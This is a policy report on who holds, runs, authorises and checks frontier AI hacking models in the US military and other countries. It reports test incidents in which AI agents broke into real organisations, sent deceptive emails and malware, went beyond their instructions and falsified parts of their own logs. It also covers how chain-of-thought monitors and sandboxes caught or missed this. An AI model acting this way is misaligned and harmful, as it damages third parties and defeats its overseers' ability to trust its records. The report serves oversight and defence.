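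The outside investigation was limited because its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not assess the company's planned fixes. They relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long records, and they say these tools are often unreliable. The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the team evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors use. OpenAI and the researchers may be describing different records, but a military custodian should make sure that an agent cannot write to the log of its own actions.

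### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six of those runs. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environment.

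The most serious breach reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

The Office of Rep. Casar criticised Anthropic in a letter because the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It took about seven months to find, which strengthens the criticism.

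At first Anthropic thought its models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and mostly blamed the faulty setup. After further experiments, it now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A warning in the instructions may therefore not be enough to keep such a model away from a civilian network.

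Irregular also ran a test for OpenAI in which models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Two rival companies with separate security teams had similar failures at the same contractor. Military commands that share a contractor could have the same problem.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

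AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, this time after deliberately allowing internet access. The institute disabled the developers' cyber filters and ran two hacking challenges a total of 122 times with several models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

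The actions included deceptive emails and malicious files sent to real people. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), they failed and AISI knows of no real harm. Axios reports that the institute regards the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 independent failures. The 10 bad runs in 122 don't give a general failure rate either, because they come from two challenges and a mix of models.

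According to Out-Law, AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. It had also made mistakes in some of the prompts. Willison, a software developer, was not at all surprised that agents in this setup attacked real targets. The setup partly explains the attacks, but Scientific American reports that some agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

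The institute had no purpose-built system for watching the test live. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, contained the incident within about an hour, and cut off everyone's access to the models later that day. Checks on outgoing data are usually meant to detect theft, but this one exposed misbehaving agents, up to three days after they had started.

### Would a guarded unit do better?

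All three organisations employed specialists, and OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their test networks were isolated, but the attacks still happened. A classified network has fewer paths to the outside than OpenAI's research systems had, so it would probably have kept these agents off the public internet. The agents could still have moved around inside it, as they did at OpenAI, and might have reached other secrets.

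A closed network also helps only while the model stays inside it. A unit can keep a model sealed off while using it to search the unit's own code for flaws, but to attack foreign networks it has to give the model a path to them. That puts the unit closer to AISI's position, where the model has live internet access and its filters are off. Operators could restrict the path to approved targets, though they may not know in advance what else those targets connect to.

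A guarded unit can remove some safeguards and keep others. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside an exercise when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software its customers get. Some of those protections are instructions to stay within the assigned task, which do not prevent a model from hacking an approved target. The result comes from OpenAI's own tests after the incident, so it may not hold for other models or real operations. It still suggests that a military should check which safeguards interfere with its work before removing them all.

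### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network control. It has also extended its *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which another AI model checks an agent's written reasoning for problems. This monitoring already covered much of OpenAI's work but not the July tests. It is now compulsory when models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests, and it covers all tool use by models in Astra's class. The most severe alerts page a responder, who should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have had to justify letting the test continue.

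Anthropic paused its cyber tests and some of its training, then built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out rules for outside testers. They should:

- keep tests off the internet by default, and confirm this before each one;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before testing begins;
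- check that each task has a solution;
- write limits as orders, such as "do not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment;
- monitor every run live and stop any that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic had begun a wider security effort in April. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But the effort overlooked tests run by outside firms. Anthropic says it is also preparing rules for partners who have Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, but has not said whether the rules will cover government agencies.

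The companies have tested some of these changes, mainly by replaying or imitating the incidents. Anthropic found that its new live blocking reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it had learned from the same incident, which makes this a weaker test.

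Newer models also behaved better in Anthropic's simulations, but not reliably. In a simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far this applies outside a simulation. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate or review the worst ones. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will be enough as agents improve.

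A military could adopt most of Anthropic's rules for testers, but it could not always check beforehand that a task has a solution. A well-defended foreign network may have no flaw that the model can find. OpenAI's agents were most likely to look elsewhere when they could not solve a task, so a hacking unit would need to give its agents a clear point at which to stop and report failure.

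## Who may authorise its use, and who checks them?

A well-guarded model can still do harm if someone approves the wrong operation. American rules on who may approve an operation differ by weapon. The Defense Department has a public directive on autonomous weapons, Congress has passed a brief policy on AI and nuclear weapons, and the presidential memorandum on cyber operations is secret. A hacking agent is most like an autonomous weapon, because both take steps that no person has individually approved. But the directive on autonomous weapons expressly excludes cyber capabilities.

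### Autonomous weapons

The department first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, said at the time that the directive set requirements but did not ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

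Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must approve it before development and again before deployment, according to Army Recognition. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They consider whether lawyers have cleared the weapon and whether realistic tests show that it works as intended. People must also be able to intervene if it starts to act in unintended ways, according to the entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

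The main exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen, and supervised defences against incoming missiles, which must fire within seconds. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. The 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

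Outsiders know little about how strict the senior reviews are. According to DefenseScoop (2023), a spokesperson said in March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet needed such a review. In August 2023 a department expert said the new process had begun but that he could not say much about it because the details were classified. So there is no public record of the reviewers rejecting a weapon.

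The reviewers approve a type of weapon, and a commander later approves each mission. Retraining an AI weapon can change what it does, so the reviewers' approval can become outdated. The directive therefore requires new tests when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A similar rule for hacking models would require a command to retest them after an update like the one that improved Mythos Preview between April and May.

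Targeting software is harder to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. By that definition, parts of the Maven Smart System might need the senior reviews. The department says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That distinction is reasonable as long as the people approving Maven's suggestions have time to reject them.

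### The missing revision

Memorandum 11 required the Secretary of Defense to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year after that. In mid-August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still had the January 2023 version. No revised text is known to have appeared since. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without announcing it, so nobody outside can say what, if anything, has changed.

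Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, warned in June that the update could radically change the American approach. In a letter to Hegseth that month, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that the present directive ensures that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, allow people to stop them, and resist enemy manipulation. He worried that 90 days was too short to study what might go wrong. He wrote that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would expel American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported about a week after the letter that he had not received a reply.

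Horowitz, who has left the department, was less concerned about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and that Congress should write into law the human role in decisions to use force. That would make the requirement harder to remove, since a secretary acting alone can rewrite a directive.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This goes further than the directive's wording. It is also hard to reconcile with the military's new targeting doctrine, an unclassified but unpublished document that the department approved in April 2026. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as a human starting each action. It forecasts later systems in which "AI initiates actions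 with human monitoring", and states that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. The passage is in a chapter on the future and authorises nothing today, but it shows how military planners expect approval to change.

### Nuclear weapons

The rule on human control is clearest for nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The statute has mattered more since June 2026, when Memorandum 11 cancelled the Biden memorandum whose framework had a similar ban. A president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum but cannot repeal a law. However, the law only states a policy and does not provide for penalties or inspections.

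In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru, and both governments affirmed in their accounts of the meeting that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statements were not a treaty and did not define human control, and neither country can check the other's systems. Both governments conceded little, because neither leader wanted to give the decision away.

The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would go further and forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS. But the ban would not cover software that only advises. A president might have minutes to respond to a warning of attack, and a model's summary of the radar data could determine his response. Nor would the ban cover a hacking agent. Some military networks serve both ordinary and nuclear forces, and a state that found an American agent inside one might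 think an attack on its nuclear weapons had begun.

### When a hacking agent chooses the steps

President Trump's 2018 memorandum lets the Secretary of Defense approve cyber operations within a mission. A human operator can tell the approver which computer the team will enter, how, with which tool, and to what effect. An AI agent finds its route as it goes, so the approver has no complete plan to read. The approver knows the goal at the start and has to set a boundary for the agent.

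Suppose Cyber Command wants to shut down a server that a hostile state uses to control drones. The Secretary approves an operation against that state's military network, and an operator gives the job to an agent. The agent gets into an outer machine but cannot reach the server. There it finds a password for a commercial hosting company in a neutral country, and the company has a trusted connection to the server.

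The approval covers reading the password, because it was on a machine the agent had permission to search, but it doesn't cover using it. The hosting company is a different owner in a different country, and it has done nothing to the United States. Its other customers could include a clinic. If the company noticed the intrusion, its government might reasonably blame Washington. The agent should stop before it logs in, and an officer with the power to approve the new target should decide whether it continues.

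OpenAI's agents took just this kind of detour when they attacked Hugging Face. The hosting company is the clearest reason for a new decision, but an approval could name several:

- the next system has an owner whom the approval does not cover, or whom the agent cannot identify;
- the route passes through another country;
- the agent would move from copying information to disrupting a system;
- the likely harm is greater than the estimate the approver saw;
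- the step would use up a secret software flaw that the government had decided to keep for something else.

The seniority of the decision-maker should depend on the reason. The officer running the mission could allow a second machine on the same military network. A decision involving a neutral country's company should go at least as high as the original approval, and perhaps to the President. The 2018 memorandum may already require this, but its text is secret. Obama's 2012 directive generally required the consent of the country where the effects would occur.

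These stops cause delays, and the password might expire while the Secretary is asleep. Planners can reduce the delay by naming likely intermediate systems beforehand and keeping an approver on call, as they do for air strikes. They can't name every system, though, so they will miss some opportunities. Software outside the model should enforce the boundary by blocking new addresses until an officer adds them. The model can't be relied on to do this itself, because in tests Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems even after researchers gave it evidence that the systems were real.

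### Are the existing rules enough?

Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, thinks that existing military rules cover the danger to civilians and that AI needs no special policy. He told Axios that the command already knows how to apply its morals and the law to a new technology. He is right about the law itself. Attacking a hospital is illegal whether an operator or an AI agent sends the commands, and a new statute would add nothing. Lawyers already advise commanders on planned operations. An AI-specific rule could also go out of date quickly, a problem Republican Senator Mike Rounds raised with NOTUS.

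But the rules work only if somebody applies them in time, and an agent's speed makes that hard. A person watching hundreds of commands go by may not notice the one that leaves the approved network until it has already succeeded. NOTUS repeats reports that Claude helped to organise about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Many people shared that work, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Early in the war, the United States also hit a girls' school that it had listed as a military site, reportedly because its data was outdated. Nobody has shown that AI caused the mistake, but it does show that a person's approval isn't a reliable check when the information behind it is wrong.

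The existing rules also set few limits on scope. They require a commander to avoid needless harm to civilians, but they don't specify how far an agent may go beyond the network named in its orders before it has to ask for authorisation again. A list like the one above would fill that gap, and the department could write one without new legislation.

Attributing an agent's act to a commander is harder still. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of Army Rangers in combat in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all pointed to an enemy position, so he authorised his men to fire. They wounded two other Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, at least in close ground combat. He is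 more open to autonomous weapons in the sky or on the open ocean, where there are fewer people to mistake for the enemy.

His account is one man's experience, and it partly undercuts his case, since the human judgment he defends was wrong that day. But it illustrates how easily the mistake could be traced, because Ramos knew what he had approved and what he had known at the time. By contrast, a cyber commander whose agent entered the hosting company might have approved only the drone server. The operator set the goal, another office accepted the latest version of the model, and the supplier trained it. The department told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command and never with the software, but that does not establish which person is responsible for what.

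A fair rule would hold commanders responsible for the limits they set and for sending out an agent they had reason to distrust. Enforcing it would require records, and the department already has AI-specific rules for software development, which is less dangerous. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 makes developers fully accountable for code that AI writes for them. A person must approve AI's changes to security-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. If ordinary programming needs such rules, Novotny's case for having no AI policy in cyber operations looks weaker, though Cyber Command may have similar rules in secret.

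### Which committee hears about it

An agency's place in the government largely determines who in Congress oversees its use of a model. The military and intelligence agencies work under separate laws and have separate reporting duties.

| How the government uses the model | Who in Congress hears | When |
|---|---|---|
| Military cyber operation that the law classes as sensitive | Armed services and defence spending committees | In writing within 48 hours afterwards |
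| Other military cyber operations | The same committees | In quarterly briefings |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees, or only eight senior members in extraordinary cases | Generally beforehand |
| Intelligence collection | Intelligence committees | Agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" |
| Office work on a shared platform | Mainly the armed services and spending committees | Through budgets and hearings, with no notice of each use |

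Whether a military operation counts as sensitive depends partly on the military's own estimate of the damage, the chance of detection and the risk of retaliation. That suits a planned operation, but an agent's actions can make the estimate wrong within an hour of starting. In the example above, planners might have rated the attack on the drone server as low risk, but Congress would have needed to hear about the agent's entry into a neutral country's company. A rule that treats any departure from an approved target as sensitive would cover such cases.

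Oversight of the agent could also change partway through a run. If the NSA sends it to copy files, the intelligence committees oversee the work. If Cyber Command then uses the same access to shut down a server, the armed services committees hear about that part. Each might see only part of what the model did. One officer heads both organisations, so he could in principle run an operation through whichever one has the committee that asks fewer questions. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this with an AI model, and moving an operation still requires a legal basis. But to rule it out, a committee would need to see the model's full log, including the activity that the other committee oversees.

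The Senate's defence bill would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. If the bill keeps the directive's definition of a weapon, a mistake by an AI hacking agent would not count as such an incident.

### Lawyers, testers and inspectors

Lawyers review a weapon before the military adopts it, and the law requires the department to give Congress the results for cyber weapons. A lawyer can study what a finished exploit does to a computer, but a model can write a different exploit in every run, so the lawyer has to judge the range of things it might do and the limits around it. That probably takes longer, and the department is trying to shorten reviews. In September Hegseth ordered lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's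 *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside that of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

This makes sense for soldiers who have no defence against drones, and the order covers only those weapons. If the same deadline applied to a hacking model, reviewers would have time to read the supplier's test results but little time to question them.

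The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983, checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that the office duplicated tests the services already ran. An independent tester is meant to duplicate some tests, because a service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to overlook its faults. The smaller office must now assess AI systems too. It may never assess a model that the department rents as software and does not label a weapon.

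The people who want the weapons could also gain more authority over testing them. The Senate's proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems would have its own authority over operational tests, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes. That would help the command find faults early, but its tests should not replace those of a tester outside the command.

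In October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gave a rare view of the department's own checks. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), it questioned officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from six projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Those from four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and those from three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which is not binding in the way a directive is. The division that teaches them had permission to hire 10 people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the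 posts, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the others.

Inspectors general can investigate inside an agency and see secret records that GAO often struggles to get. The Defense Department and the NSA each have one. They usually investigate after something has gone wrong, and the Secretary of Defense can stop an inquiry into sensitive operations on national security grounds, though Congress must then be told. Their independence also depends partly on presidents not removing them, and Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general in January 2025.

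### What the public can still see

The public has also lost some information about who is in charge. Vincent found that after the Super Intelligence Office redesigned its website in November 2026, the leadership page listed only Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had named other officials. Spokespeople would not give an updated structure or confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, and an unnamed source said several senior posts were empty.

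Savan Kong, a former department official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that the name of the person in charge of Maven "isn't a minor detail". Suppliers, Congress and the troops who use the system need to know whom to call when it fails. A half-finished website could be an innocent explanation, but it would not have stopped a spokesperson from answering the question.

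The threshold for covered frontier models is classified. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, points out that the government could widen or narrow the range of models it reviews without public notice or consultation. If officials raised the threshold to spare a favoured company, or lowered it to put pressure on another, outsiders would see only the result. Independent researchers also couldn't check whether the benchmark measures the right skills.

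Congress may also find it harder to get information from the companies. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency immediately about congressional requests that concern their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. If a committee doubted the official account of an AI incident and asked the company that built the model, the administration would now know about the request before the committee received an answer.

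There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A published benchmark would help adversaries, and it would also let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. If an enemy knew that American AI agents never entered hospital networks, it could put its command servers there. Foreign spies can more easily approach or hack officials whose names are public. Even learning that a certain model works against a certain kind of network could prompt a target to rebuild its own.

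These reasons apply to targets, methods and test questions. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the information from members of Congress entitled to see it, or from a cleared outside tester. The government could also publish how many models it has designated and the date of any change to the threshold without revealing any exploits. The name of Maven's director had been public in August.

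## How do other countries place these capabilities?

Few governments say publicly who has custody of their most dangerous AI models, who runs them, who approves their use and who checks. Britain has published the most about the organisations involved. Outsiders rely largely on the army's purchasing notices for information about China, and on intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously for information about Israel. The public information about Britain and China deals partly with hacking, while that about Israel, Ukraine and Russia mostly concerns finding and striking targets.

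### Britain

In Britain, the civilian AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models, while a separate organisation, the National Cyber Force, attacks foreign networks. The force is a joint military and intelligence unit created in 2020.

AISI has also given the intelligence services a way to reach new models. In April 2026 Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts, chiefly the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had access to Mythos Preview through the institute. One of GCHQ's former top AI officers, Adam Beaumont, was AISI's interim director in May, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It isn't clear whether GCHQ's staff could run Mythos or only saw AISI's results. Anthropic presumably kept the weights either way, and AISI has no regulatory power to require access.

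The American government exposed this weakness in September when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a letter in which AISI's director said that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, although AISI did test GPT-6 Astra. By 11 October Washington had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister said testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. An intelligence agency that relied on AISI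 for new models would also have had to wait, even though no British official had decided on the delay.

The British government is expanding its defensive use of AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits two pilot projects with helping to find and fix over 1,000 potential flaws in government systems, and ministers plan to extend them. GCHQ is also building frontier AI into the software it uses to translate foreign languages and search the data it collects, according to Computer Weekly. Nobody has reported whether the National Cyber Force uses a frontier model for hacking.

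The National Cyber Force takes its staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and a defence research laboratory. Its commander reports to both the general in charge of Cyber and Specialist Operations Command and the director of GCHQ, according to the force's *About us* page. The defence secretary and the foreign secretary share political responsibility. If the general and the director disagreed about whether to shut down a foreign network or keep quietly reading it, they would probably have to take the dispute to ministers. In the United States, General Rudd could settle the question himself because he leads both organisations involved. The first British commander came from GCHQ and the second from the armed forces, according to The Record's *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*. A third has since taken over, but the government had not released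 the new commander's name when The Record reported the appointment.

The military side of this partnership changed in 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *Cyber & Specialist Operations Command* describes how the ministry built that command out of the older Strategic Command. The new command includes the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, which has more than 700 people. Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025), which uses the force's earlier name, explains that the force sets the military's priorities for offensive cyber operations but doesn't carry out the operations. Carolyn Swinney, a serving air force officer, argues in a chapter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) that the change ties hacking more closely to military plans, because some of the National Cyber Force's priorities used to come from outside the military chain of command. The National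 Cyber Force paid for the collection, though some contributors question British policy.

In November 2026, General Rob Magowan, who had taken over the command that year, confirmed that the National Cyber Force was conducting offensive operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to Anews' *UK confirms offensive cyber operations targeting Russia, China, Iran, North Korea* (2026). He did not describe any specific operation or the tools involved.

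It is harder to find out who approves each attack. In IT Pro's *UK military 'hunt forces' look to track down cyber criminals*, the commander of the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force said that its operations often need the defence secretary's approval, but he was discussing defensive teams that go abroad with the host country's consent. For the National Cyber Force, the Intelligence Services Act of 1994 lets a minister authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. According to National Cyber Force (2021), the Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews how the force uses its legal powers, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has an oversight role. These bodies are better placed to judge whether an operation was lawful than whether an AI agent was likely to stay within the operation's limits. AISI knows more about that, partly because agents in its July test attacked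 real targets, but no public document gives it a role in checking the force.

### China

In April 2024 China abolished its Strategic Support Force, which had combined military space, cyber and electronic warfare units since the end of 2015. The Cyberspace Force took over cyber attacks and military cyber espionage, the Aerospace Force took over the satellites, and the Information Support Force took over the networks that the rest of the military depends on. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, does its own hacking, much of it through private contractors.

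This chain of command is highly centralised, but the military's AI purchases look scattered. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI purchasing notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. Individual units asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for training hackers, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". That August, another unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Private firms won most of the contracts to build such tools, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

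Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a PLA unit can have custody of the model as well as operating access to it. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed requests for AI chips, and most were for equipment on the military's own premises.

Buying notices are weak evidence of what the PLA actually uses, because a unit may never receive what it asked for. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the notices they studied reveal little about China's offensive cyber abilities. Recorded Future (2025) thought the PLA was likely using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but based this on a defence contractor's claim. Reuters, in a review carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not establish whether all the products in the patents and tenders it studied existed, and the extent of deployment is a state secret.

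Chinese hackers have reportedly used an American model as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be state-sponsored had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers got Claude to help by presenting their work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic closed their accounts, but no company could cut off access to a model downloaded onto a Chinese base. Outsiders cannot confirm from Anthropic's report that the Chinese state was responsible.

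China also has a different rule for newly discovered software flaws. Since September 2021, software makers have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. A Chinese company that used a model to check its own products would have to report every flaw the model found, perhaps before customers had a fix. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shared these reports with organisations linked to the Ministry of State Security.

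No published rule specifies who must approve a Chinese cyber attack, although the Central Military Commission presumably approves the serious ones. Party and military inspectors check the armed forces, but no independent court or legislature is known to do so.

### France

France has put the development of military AI in one agency, AMIAD. The Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024) attaches the agency to the defence minister. AMIAD was due to get a classified supercomputer called Asgard by the end of 2025 to train models and adapt them to military work. The ministry also announced 15 data and AI centres close to operational units, so the agency's tools are meant to reach those units. France planned to spend more than €2 billion on defence AI by 2030, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of a January 2025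 hearing.

AMIAD also manages a three-year agreement with Mistral, a French AI company, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The agreement covers tools for staff work, data analysis and operational decisions. The ministry has declared defence AI an essential security interest and wants full control of it from design to deployment, according to AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle, l’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, a repost by an association of former intelligence staff.

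France can therefore keep both a model and the computer that runs it under national control, but it still needs foreign parts. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, won the Asgard contract together with the French firm Orange. A job notice from the Ministère des Armées, *Ingénieur IA spécialisé en modèles de fondation*, lists 1,024 processors that appear to come from Nvidia, another American company. The American government could stop France from buying the next generation of chips, but Asgard would keep running. Britain is more exposed, since a single American request interrupted AISI's access to new models. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, points out that France cannot match the spending of the leading AI powers, so its independence may leave it with lower-quality AI.

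AMIAD builds tools and does not command cyber attacks. There is no public evidence that it has built a hacking model. According to the public doctrine of 2019, the military's cyber command runs cyber attacks under the chief of the defence staff and the President. A civilian agency, ANSSI, protects government networks, so France separates attack from defence more clearly than the United States does at the NSA. Parliament can question AMIAD's director about plans and money, but there is little public evidence about who examines particular operations.

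### Israel

Israel developed some of its best-known military AI inside intelligence units, then used it to choose targets for the rest of the force. Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence and hacking, built a system called Lavender, according to April 2024 reports in The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Lavender rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Another system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to strike. The army itself has said it uses the Gospel to produce targets quickly.

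The account of Lavender came from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. By their account, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists after a check of a sample found it was right about nine times in ten. Some officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

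In both accounts analysts used the software, but the accounts differ on how much work they did afterwards. The six officers may not be typical of the whole army, and the army has not released the records that could prove them wrong. If the officers are right, a person still had release authority for each strike, but the important decision was made earlier, when the list was trusted.

An intelligence unit can build its own software and still depend on a foreign company. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Israel's military lawyers advise on targets and investigate possible violations, and a parliamentary committee can question the army in secret, but the most visible result in this case came from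 a newspaper's reporting and a supplier's decision.

### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia have created separate forces for drones, as the United States plans to do with its Autonomous Warfare Command. President Zelensky ordered the creation of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024. In November 2025, a Russian officer announced that Russia had formed its equivalent.

Ukrainian brigades outside the drone force still have their own drone crews. A government scheme gives units points for confirmed hits, and they can spend the points on drones of their choice. A front-line unit therefore has custody of its equipment, operates it, and usually picks targets within its commander's orders. Crews must submit video to earn points, so headquarters gets an unusually good record of what they hit. But because the scheme rewards hits, it is better at catching false claims than poor judgment.

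The AI in these drones is also very different from a frontier model. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS described small models, trained on limited data, that run on cheap chips. They mainly help a drone navigate or follow a target that a person has already chosen. If jamming cuts the operator's link on the final approach, the drone can continue on its own. Distributing such software is fairly safe, because an enemy who captures a drone gets one narrow tool that will soon be out of date.

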